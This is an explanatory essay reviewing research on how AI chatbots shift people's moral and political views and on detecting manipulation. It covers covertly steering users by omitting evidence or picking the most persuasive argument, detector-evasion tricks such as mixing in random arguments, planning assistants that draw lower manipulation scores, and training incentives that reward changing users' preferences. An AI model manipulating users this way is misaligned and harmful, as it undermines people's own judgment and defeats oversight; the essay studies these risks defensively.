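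The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks. High ratings for control acts fell significantly, while ratings for the acts the chatbot had defended stayed about the same. The researchers take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the ratings the chatbot had never tried to change were moving closer to those it had lowered, so part of the drop at follow-up would probably have happened without the chatbot. The equivalent comparison for the acts it had condemned was not statistically significant.

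The control conversations also gave people no reason to think about the acts. Five minutes of thought might moderate a snap judgment even if the chatbot presented both sides fairly. A better experiment would include a chatbot that presents both sides, and would sometimes try to move people toward more extreme judgments.

People may also change a rating without much conviction. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested 663 people on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and the interests of others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. An AI always recommended the selfish choice, which here meant breaking the promise. Some participants read plausible reasons for the recommendation, some read only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd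 reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated.

A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice on a 100-point scale, and one with good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. The researchers conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. Someone who changes their answer by deferring has gained no new reason for it, and may change it back when another adviser disagrees.

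### General moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure moral views more basic than opinions about single acts. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do more good, and the other argued for doing whatever produced the best overall outcome.

First, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and answered them again. Two weeks after that, they answered them alone again. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better result overall. In the other half it wouldn't, so both outlooks would reject it. By comparing the answers, the researchers could estimate separately how much each person objected to harmful acts as such and how much they cared about consequences.

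Among people who talked with the rule-based chatbot, the average score on the rule-based measure rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked with the other chatbot, the average outcome-based score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. Both initial shifts were large, about as big as the typical distance between one participant and the average at the start. After two weeks, about 70% of the first shift and about 80% of the second remained.

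Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, and the two groups started with almost the same views and then diverged. But the participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot. They may also have learned a method for solving puzzles about sacrificing one person to save several, without using it in their own lives.

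In another experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots changed people's willingness to vote for 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been programmed to promote. They estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's rule-based leanings, made them less willing to vote for all 11, including a right to abortion, torture in the interrogation of terrorists, and a ban on most private gun ownership. The largest effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect through people's outcome-based leanings.

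These figures are estimates of an indirect effect and depend on assumptions about what caused what, so they are weaker evidence than a simple difference in votes. If they are right, a chatbot that had only discussed imaginary dilemmas with Karin could make her less willing to support a new law on salmon farms. A safeguard that checked conversations for political arguments would miss this. The chatbot would also slow change in general, including change she would endorse.

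### Policy opinions and expert persuaders

The evidence that AI can change political opinions in a single conversation is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

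The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a conversation about a neutral subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also moved opinions 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did.

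Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. This suggests the AI won mainly by giving people more information, or at least more claims, in the time available.

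Most of the effect later disappeared. The researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is far from permanent corruption, though it could still matter in a close vote.

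### Donations and petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. Participants talked about Save the Children with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

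People can also act differently without changing their values. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to get British adults to put their names and email addresses on real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

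The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If a chatbot gets someone who has always cared about hens to sign a petition on their behalf, it has affected politics without causing value drift or endorsed change. Its success with petitions therefore shows little about whether it can corrupt people's values.

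An AI that isn't trying to raise money may have no effect on donations. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 400 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. But they planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

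The AI's advice changed little because it was so close to what people already wanted to do. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as theirs. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. So a model's answers to test questions may reveal little about how it will influence the people it talks to. The experiment also shows that people can find an adviser convincing without following its advice, which is another reason not to rely on ratings of convincingness to detect influence.

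### Hidden persuasion over eight weeks

People talking to a chatbot in an experiment have to discuss the subject the researchers chose, but at home they mostly discuss other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After the first four weeks, some people's chatbots spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of the people with ordinary chatbots had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

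The researchers estimated that, in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

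One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income, which came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people with persuasive chatbots, 40% never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received a hidden argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

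The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last day, the hidden arguments' effect was 0.099. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the figure suggests timing explains part of the gap. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain after ten months.

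The steered version of Karin's story combines features of both conditions. Her assistant hides its aim, but she raises the subject herself and talks about it for months, so it has many chances to steer her. A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the eight weeks began is closer to her case. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

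This is close to a direct comparison of the steered and both-sides versions, with the kind of control the Hong Kong experiment lacked. It suggests that one-sided information can change opinions for at least a few weeks when people are already discussing the subject. But the effect was less than half that of the open conversation about basic income, and opinions about social media may be easier to change than moral convictions.

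### Why the results differ

The chatbot's instructions seem to matter a lot. In the experiments with large effects, researchers had told it to persuade people or to argue from one moral theory. Without such instructions, ChatGPT mostly went along with what people already wanted to do with their £97. This is a reason to limit what companies may instruct their chatbots to promote, rather than moral conversation in general. But the laptop dilemma experiment suggests that a chatbot that hasn't been told to promote a view can still change people's answers by giving verdicts, so a company could influence people without intending to.

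How far views change also depends on the topic. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive questions. If they are right, AI would change views on abortion less than views on farmed fish, which most people, like Karin, have hardly thought about. AI may be able to do both the most harm and the most good on new moral questions, because people have fewer settled views to defend.

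The remaining differences come largely from what the researchers measured and when. Ratings given straight after a conversation are the easiest to change, and nearly all of the largest effects in these experiments are changes in such ratings. The effects on policy opinions and donations had mostly or entirely disappeared when the researchers checked months later. The changes in moral judgments lasted better, but nobody checked them after more than about two weeks, which is too soon to conclude that moral views are less likely to change back.

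### Change over years

Nobody has measured how years of conversation with AI affect a person's values. The most important unknown is whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If a conversation's effect fades at a steady rate and 15% of it is left after ten months, roughly as for the policy opinions, it loses about 17% of its remaining strength each month. If someone had a similar conversation every month, and each added as much as the first, the total effect would eventually be nearly six times that of a single conversation. Later conversations would probably add less, since the person would already have heard the best arguments. But even if they only restored what had faded, a change that looks temporary in an experiment would last as long as the person kept using the assistant.

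The eight-week experiment gives little sign that effects build up. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for hidden arguments received over twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. But even they received only about two each on average, fewer than someone could hear in one evening.

In a study lasting several years, people's values would change for many reasons, and it would be hard to find a comparison group that didn't use AI. Researchers could instead randomly assign volunteers to assistants that approach moral questions differently, such as one that argues for its own view and one that presents both sides. They would need to measure how people live as well as what they say, and ask about moral questions the assistants had never discussed with them.

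Researchers would also need to find out whether people accept the changes. Existing experiments mostly measure how far people move, without distinguishing changes they would endorse from changes they would reject. At the end of a study, researchers could tell participants what instructions their assistant had followed, show them any arguments it had left out, and ask for their views again. If participants returned to their old views, that would show the change had been drift, while those who kept their new views would have some claim to call them their own.

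## Telling manipulation from persuasion by good reasons

Showing people afterwards what an assistant left out may reveal that it manipulated them. Protecting them during the conversation requires a way to identify which changes of mind to stop. One obvious way is to ask the person whose mind is changing, though their answer may depend on when they are asked.

### The endorsement problem

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant then ignores her original request and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up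 content and approves of what it did, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Neither the earlier nor the later Alice is a reliable judge. Earlier selves can be wrong: a slave owner in 1750 would have objected in advance to any conversation likely to make him an abolitionist. The later Alice's approval doesn't rule out manipulation, since a successful manipulator leaves people grateful, as the cult member was.

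Karin's opinion of the change, whether before or after the conversations, can't distinguish the two versions of her story. Before the conversations, she might well have refused to become someone who worries about salmon, however it happened. Afterwards, she is glad of the change in both versions. It works better to ask whether she would accept the change if she learned how it came about, but this requires someone who can tell her how it did.

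Recent definitions of manipulation are therefore based on the process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Karin's steering assistant might meet the condition about evidence but would fail the one about goals. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as covert pursuit of a goal that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

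A safeguard still has to recognise such a process from the outside. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI needs to know what caused a change in someone's moral choices to tell whether to respect it. The person's later answers should count for more if they were still working out what they thought, but perhaps for less if they had stopped considering all the information.

### Christiano's argument about predictable influence

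Christiano, who proposed postponing moral deliberation, argued in a 2021 exchange with Dai that an AI could resist manipulation by predicting how messages would affect its owner.

Let X be how much Karin would think salmon matter after ideal deliberation, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10. Nobody can observe X. Her assistant, which is trustworthy in this example, observes X′, the judgment she actually reaches after reading and talking to people. It uses X′ as evidence for its best estimate of X, called X″, and does her shopping accordingly. A seafood company wants to sell her more salmon, so it sends her a message, M, designed to lower X′ in the hope that this will also lower X″.

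Suppose the assistant knows everything the company knows, and its estimate before M arrives is 6. If the company could predict that M would bring the estimate down to 5, the assistant could predict this too. But an estimate that the assistant expects to lower isn't its best estimate, so it should already have been at 5. On average, then, the estimate after M must equal the estimate before it:

E(X″ after M) = X″ before M

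The estimate can still change, because Karin may react in a way nobody expected. But the company can't predict which way it will change, so it gains nothing by sending the message.

The assistant would discount the predictable part of Karin's reaction. Suppose M is a slick video that lowers almost anyone's rating by two points, whether or not fish matter. If her rating falls from 6 to 4, the assistant has learned nothing about X. If it falls only to 5, that is a smaller drop than most people would have, and the assistant might raise its estimate.

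This reasoning is sound, but it protects only the assistant's estimate, not Karin's beliefs. She could come away from the video convinced that fish feel nothing while her assistant went on leaving salmon off the shopping list. To protect her beliefs as well, the assistant would have to warn her about the video or block it. Christiano expected automated systems to look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have. If a message would lead him to a false conclusion, for example, the systems could explain the error. He also imagined that people who wanted his attention would normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so that even failed attacks would cost them something.

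Christiano thought defenders could keep up with attackers because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. An attacker who writes a hundred messages and sends the most effective one has to predict their effects, and an equally capable defender can make the same predictions.

He admitted that real cases are more complicated. Attackers may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. An AI that defers to its owner also does more than treat her opinions as evidence. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that X refers to, which is also the main difficulty for idealization procedures. This last problem seems the most serious for moral questions. If two reasonable ways of deliberating lead Karin to different values of X, her assistant can't determine whether a message has moved her away from both values or only from one to the other.

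### Selection among natural-sounding arguments

Dai worried about an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about morality but that an AI has optimised to bring the listener to a particular conclusion. Any false step in it is a philosophical one that neither the listener nor their AI can detect. In a simple version suggested by Christiano, the attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always says the one that most favours its conclusion. No single remark is suspicious, but the small errors add up.

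An example with invented numbers shows how far this could go. Suppose the cases for and against fish are equally strong, but each argument Karin hears still moves her rating a little, up or down at random, depending on the wording and her mood. These changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so about two thirds of them are smaller than 0.2 points. If an honest partner gives her twenty arguments without regard to their effect, her expected net change is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9 points.

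A steering partner thinks of eight arguments each time and uses the one that will raise Karin's rating most. The highest of eight random draws averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so each argument adds about 0.28 points and twenty add about 5.7. If Karin started at 2, she would end up near 8 after hearing only things that an honest person might also have said.

A defender could catch this fairly quickly. A rise of 0.28 after one argument is weak evidence, since about one honest argument in thirteen has at least that much effect. But after five arguments the expected rise is 1.4 points, which about one honest conversation in 1,400 would reach. After twenty, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Christiano argued the same without numbers, saying that after a few instances the defender would notice that the errors keep pushing in one direction.

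This calculation assumes that the defender has a trusted baseline and knows that honest arguments have an average effect of zero on Karin's rating. Suppose instead that the evidence favours fish, and an honest argument raises her rating by 0.28 on average. An honest conversation would then move her by the same 5.7 points. Christiano acknowledged the difficulty. The attacker knows which arguments it rejected, but the defender sees only the ones it used, and so may not be able to tell a biased selection from a strong case.

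The defender might also check how much the arguments vary in their effect, because selected arguments vary less than honest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.2. But the attacker could hide this by choosing arguments at random a quarter of the time. The variation would then look almost the same as for honest arguments, and Karin would still move by about 4.3 points.

The defender must also be about as good as the attacker at judging how each argument affects Karin. If only the attacker knows that she is easily swayed on evenings when she feels low, the defender will wrongly attribute the effect of her mood to the argument.

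Finally, the defender needs enough observations. A more patient attacker might think of only two arguments each time and use the better one, which would add about 2.3 points after twenty arguments. Roughly six honest conversations in a thousand would produce a rise that large by chance, so a company that flagged every such rise would wrongly flag about 6,000 of every million honest conversations.

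An auditor could detect small effects by looking at many users together. If an assistant chose the better of two arguments only a tenth of the time, it would move each user by about 0.23 points over twenty arguments, far too little to notice in one person. But the average change across a thousand users would normally be within about 0.03 points of zero, so an auditor who could see all their conversations would notice a rise of 0.23. The auditor would still need an honest assistant for comparison. Velez and colleagues used a balanced chatbot on social media for this, but someone had to decide what counted as balanced.

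### Filters that suspect every surprise

A defender could instead use a person's normal behaviour as the baseline. Dai described how this might go wrong if Christiano's AI predicted what Dai would naturally say and treated anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated Dai. People also change their minds without being attacked, so the AI would have to predict those changes too. If Dai came to an unexpected moral view and wanted to discuss it, Dai's own AI might warn that mentioning it would increase the risk of being blocked.

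Under such a system, moral progress would depend on which changes of view the filters predicted. If a merchant in 1750 came to oppose slavery after talking to a Quaker, his friends' filters would flag him as compromised, and his friends might never hear his reasons. Dai feared the failure could become permanent, because people could no longer work together to improve the filters if any offer of help might be an attack.

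Christiano replied that he had meant judging a message by what it does, without trying to work out whether its sender is malicious or compromised. He also thought that undetectable selection could work only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know but the listener and their AI don't. But this exception seems to cover a large part of moral reflection. Karin has never worked on a salmon farm or studied fish nerves, so she has to learn about both from strangers.

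### Detectors in tests

Most detectors that researchers have tested look for recognisable tactics, such as flattery and pressure. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models play users and assistants in conversations about eight kinds of decisions, and told some assistants to steer users towards poor choices. In one conversation, the user wanted to report unethical behaviour at work. The assistant praised the integrity of the user's father, described how reporting could end in a dead-end job, and recommended a more cautious plan that would let the user keep feeding the family dog.

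The detectors were language models that judged whether an assistant was manipulative, answering yes or no. They rarely flagged honest assistants, but they missed an average of 73% of the manipulative ones. When they instead gave a score from 0 to 10, with 2 as the threshold, they missed 20%. A threshold that low might cause more false alarms in ordinary use, where honest advisers also reassure people and mention risks.

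Two results are discouraging for moral reflection. Assistants that planned their strategy had more success with users, and the detectors gave them lower manipulation scores. Detection was most accurate for financial decisions, perhaps because misleading claims about an investment are easier to spot than subtle pressure on an ethical question. But this was a small hackathon project with simulated users and models that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

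*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested detection on a much larger scale, with 619,600 replies from 15 models serving customers for a company. Fourteen pushed the company's goal, and 12 targeted customers who had mentioned distress or money trouble. Detectors trained for the task distinguished pushes that exploited such a vulnerability from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy, or 83% if they also saw the customer's message. AI judges without this training reached at most 62%. The trained detectors did noticeably worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training data.

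Even 79% may be too low for a filter that blocks messages. Suppose one push in a hundred exploits a weakness, and the detector is wrong about 21% of each kind. Out of 10,000 pushes, it would catch 79 of the 100 exploitative ones and wrongly flag 2,079 others, about 26 false alarms for every correct one. People could use such a detector to choose which conversations to examine, but it would block a great deal of legitimate influence if it blocked messages without human review.

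Researchers can also compare a model's answer with the private reasoning it writes first. *CogManip* (2026) classifies an AI as fabricating if its reasoning contains no solid evidence for a claim but its answer gives the user specific false figures to support it. A similar comparison might expose Karin's assistant if its reasoning mentioned studies that found no signs of pain and its answer left them out. This would work only if the reasoning recorded what the assistant was really doing.

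### Signs of distorted values in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?* in January 2026. It looked for distorted beliefs, values and actions in people's ordinary use of Claude, covering 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A more capable model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not authentically theirs, or act against their own values.

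Severe risks were rare. The most common was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The severe risk of distorted value judgments appeared in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. When value judgments were at risk, users had nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answer.

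The researchers used a stricter test for actual distortion, which required the user to adopt a moral view from the AI and later regret or disown it because of the AI's influence. They counted a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user thought the AI's view over and felt that the new position was their own. Signs of learning included arguing back and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". Changing a moral view because the AI had corrected a factual mistake also counted as learning. If the evidence was unclear, the model was to answer "unknown".

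By this test, the researchers found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. They judged false beliefs by a different standard and found them in 0.048%. They found no distorted value judgments, but warn that some may have occurred, since people may regret a change without telling the chatbot, or may never notice it. They also had no confirmed example to check this part of the classifier against, so nobody knows whether it would detect one. In a check of 50 conversations, the model's risk rating matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

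The test for distorted values has the same weakness as asking the later self. In the steered version of her story, Karin raised objections, felt she had reached her own view and never regretted it, so she would show every sign of genuine learning. The test could also mistake persuasion by good reasons for distortion. Someone might accept a sound argument against eating meat, abandon the view after friends laughed at him, and blame the chatbot for convincing him.

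The risk ratings might miss Karin's case too. An AI gets the lowest rating for value distortion if it offers several perspectives and imposes no judgment, and an assistant that steers cleverly could appear to do both. The rating for false beliefs covers biased information, but the rating model assessed one conversation at a time and would have needed to identify which studies were missing.

Users' ratings weren't a reliable warning sign either. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

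### When an AI changes the preferences that judge it

Approval matters because developers use people's ratings to train AI systems. If manipulated people give high ratings, training may reward manipulation even though no developer wants it. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem in which a person's preferences can change, whereas most training methods assume they are fixed. The score an action receives, Rθ, depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same action may score badly under the person's old state of mind and well under the new one.

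Take Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He would score the first one his AI shows him at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him n conspiracy theories in a row is worth

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so an AI that plans at least that far ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximise long-term clicks have a very similar objective.

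They compared eight ways of deciding whose scores should count and found a serious flaw in each. If the AI uses only Bob's final scores, it has an incentive to convert him even when it plans only a single step. Standard training on human feedback is similar, because people judge an answer after it could have influenced them. This may help explain sycophancy. Using Bob's initial scores protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the AI will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt.

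Acting on a person's initial preferences can also lead to an outcome they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. Idealized preferences can have the same weakness, since an AI that served them might still push him away from those preferences.

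Other options compare the AI's influence with what would have happened without it. An AI could use the scores Bob would have given if the AI had never existed, but this would rule out helping him become wiser than he would have been without it. Forbidding the AI to change his development at all might leave almost nothing it is allowed to do. Making the AI consider only the next step removes some incentives to manipulate but not others. Clickbait, for example, gets a click at once, and only a system that plans further ahead can account for the trust it loses later.

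The most cautious option allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but it would also let the Karin who likes cheap salmon veto the conversations that present both sides. The rule prevents drift by letting each present self block changes, including those that would make the person better.

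Carroll and colleagues also observe that, with a different story, the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose the AI offers Bob violin lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson and loves the rest. The scores are the same as before, but most people would now call the influence education. To distinguish education from indoctrination, a system therefore needs information about how the change came about as well as the scores.

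It is less clear how strongly present training methods reward this kind of influence. *Who's in Charge?* tested a model that scores answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment and 32 generated answers to each. Selecting the answers the scoring model rated highest did not much change the share that took over the user's judgment. So on these prompts, the model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it.

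### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Later work puts more weight on letting preferences develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that holds users to their past preferences will fit them less well as their surroundings change. It cites Kanwal and Tran, who argue that aligning AI means regulating its influence on how people's preferences develop.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI can shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a reference policy. Small changes would be allowed without anyone having to decide whether they were improvements. But someone would have to choose the reference policy, and the right choice, according to the paper, depends on the person's culture and stage of life.

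In the twenty-argument example, a limit of 0.3 points per argument would hardly slow the attacker, who gains only 0.28 on average. A total limit of two points would stop the steering after about seven arguments. But it would also stop an honest conversation at the same point if the evidence favoured fish, and it would have stopped a slave owner from becoming an abolitionist in one long talk. The total limit might work better as a signal to pause. Once Karin had moved two points, her assistant could present the strongest opposing case from an independent source before continuing. If a biased selection of arguments had changed her mind, the opposing case might change it back, while a change based on good evidence should usually last.

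## Whether openness about an AI's aims protects people

Filters, detectors and limits on influence all depend on judging from the outside whether an assistant is steering someone. It would be simpler if people knew from the start what the assistant was trying to do. If Karin had known on the first evening that her assistant was trying to get her to give up salmon, she could have asked about the missing studies or switched to another assistant.

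Openness about an AI can take at least four forms. A company can tell people that they are talking to an AI, or that the AI is trying to persuade them. It can publish the values it trains the AI toward. It can also check what the AI actually pursues and report the result. This last form is much harder, but it is probably the only one that would have exposed Karin's assistant.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

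A label should stop people from mistaking a machine's output for a person's testimony. If forty comments in favour of a new salmon farm appear on a council's website, a councillor may take them for the views of forty residents. A label would show that a program wrote them all. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

Labels seem to do much less to reduce the effect of the arguments themselves. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved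 opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although more than nine in ten people who saw one believed it. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment also knew they were talking to a chatbot, and it still changed their moral ratings.

This is not entirely a failure, since a good argument is just as good when it comes from a machine. If a label had made people reject whatever an AI told them, Karin would also have lost the benefit of the both-sides conversations. But she knew all along that her assistant was an AI, so she would have learned nothing from a label.

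### Warning people about bias

A warning that an AI is biased, or is meant to persuade, should give people a reason to check its claims and look for opposing arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. An AI assistant, which the researchers had biased towards one side, suggested how to continue their sentences.

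A survey afterwards found that people who had used the assistant had moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning prevented the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

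The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. Suppose Karin is writing to the council about a new salmon farm. She types "Salmon in crowded pens" and the assistant offers "are in constant pain". She changes "constant" to "frequent" and feels that she has corrected it. A warning might make her doubt the assistant, but she may not doubt the sentence, because it now seems to be her own.

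*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same kind of influence in an experiment on posts about social media, and independent judges could see it in what the 1,506 participants wrote. This complicates Rivelli's advice that people write down their reasons in their own words, because the word processor may now supply some of the words. It also limits what labels can do, because Karin's letter would reach the council as the view of a resident, which it partly is. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also raises the concern that developers will train future models on such texts, which could entrench the bias and contribute to lock-in.

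These warnings were about bias in general. People might do better if they knew which way an assistant leaned and what it tended to leave out. But they can know exactly what an AI's aim is and still be persuaded, as they were when a chatbot argued openly against their view of basic income. Changing one's mind after hearing an open case for one side may be reasonable and is not necessarily value drift, though it would be wise to hear the other side before acting on the new view.

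### Chatbots that sound neutral about religion

A company can warn people only about a bias it knows of. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes two studies from May 2026 that found biases users would have trouble noticing and developers may never have intended.

In one study, a team that included researchers from Brigham Young University gave 20 models 182 pairs of questions about changing religion. In each pair, one question was about moving from one position to another, and the other was about the reverse move. The models were generally more positive about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í Faith than about leaving them. The opposite was true for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses.

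A woman who asks whether to leave the Catholic Church might get a cautious, sympathetic answer that seems fair. She won't see the warmer answer the same model gives to someone thinking of joining. The bias shows only when someone compares the two answers, and ordinary users ask only about the move they are considering.

The other study gave 27 models 150 questions on topics such as grief, forgiveness and honesty, and surveyed 1,125 people from 14 religious categories. The models mentioned religion less often than the respondents expected, especially in practical advice about marriage, family conflict or addiction. This is less clearly a fault. A widower who has never believed in God may be glad of advice that doesn't mention prayer, and survey respondents' expectations don't determine what good advice contains. But a believer who gets only secular suggestions week after week may slowly stop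 thinking of faith as relevant to such problems, even if the models never criticize it.

Neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. They do show that a calm tone is poor evidence of neutrality, and that an AI could promote a view even if its developer truthfully says this was never the aim.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Publishing an AI's intended values lets people know what to expect from it and check its behavior against those values. In January 2026, Anthropic published the document it calls Claude's constitution, which it uses in training. Under this document, Claude may change people's beliefs by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. By default, Claude should keep its opinions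 on divisive political questions to itself, which is also the default in OpenAI's rules for its models.

Anthropic's constitution also includes the rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to asking whether the person would endorse the change if they learned how it came about. In the both-sides version of Karin's story, the assistant could tell her everything it had done. In the steered version, it would have to tell her that it left out four studies because they might have reassured her, and that it waited until she was feeling low to mention the diseased fish.

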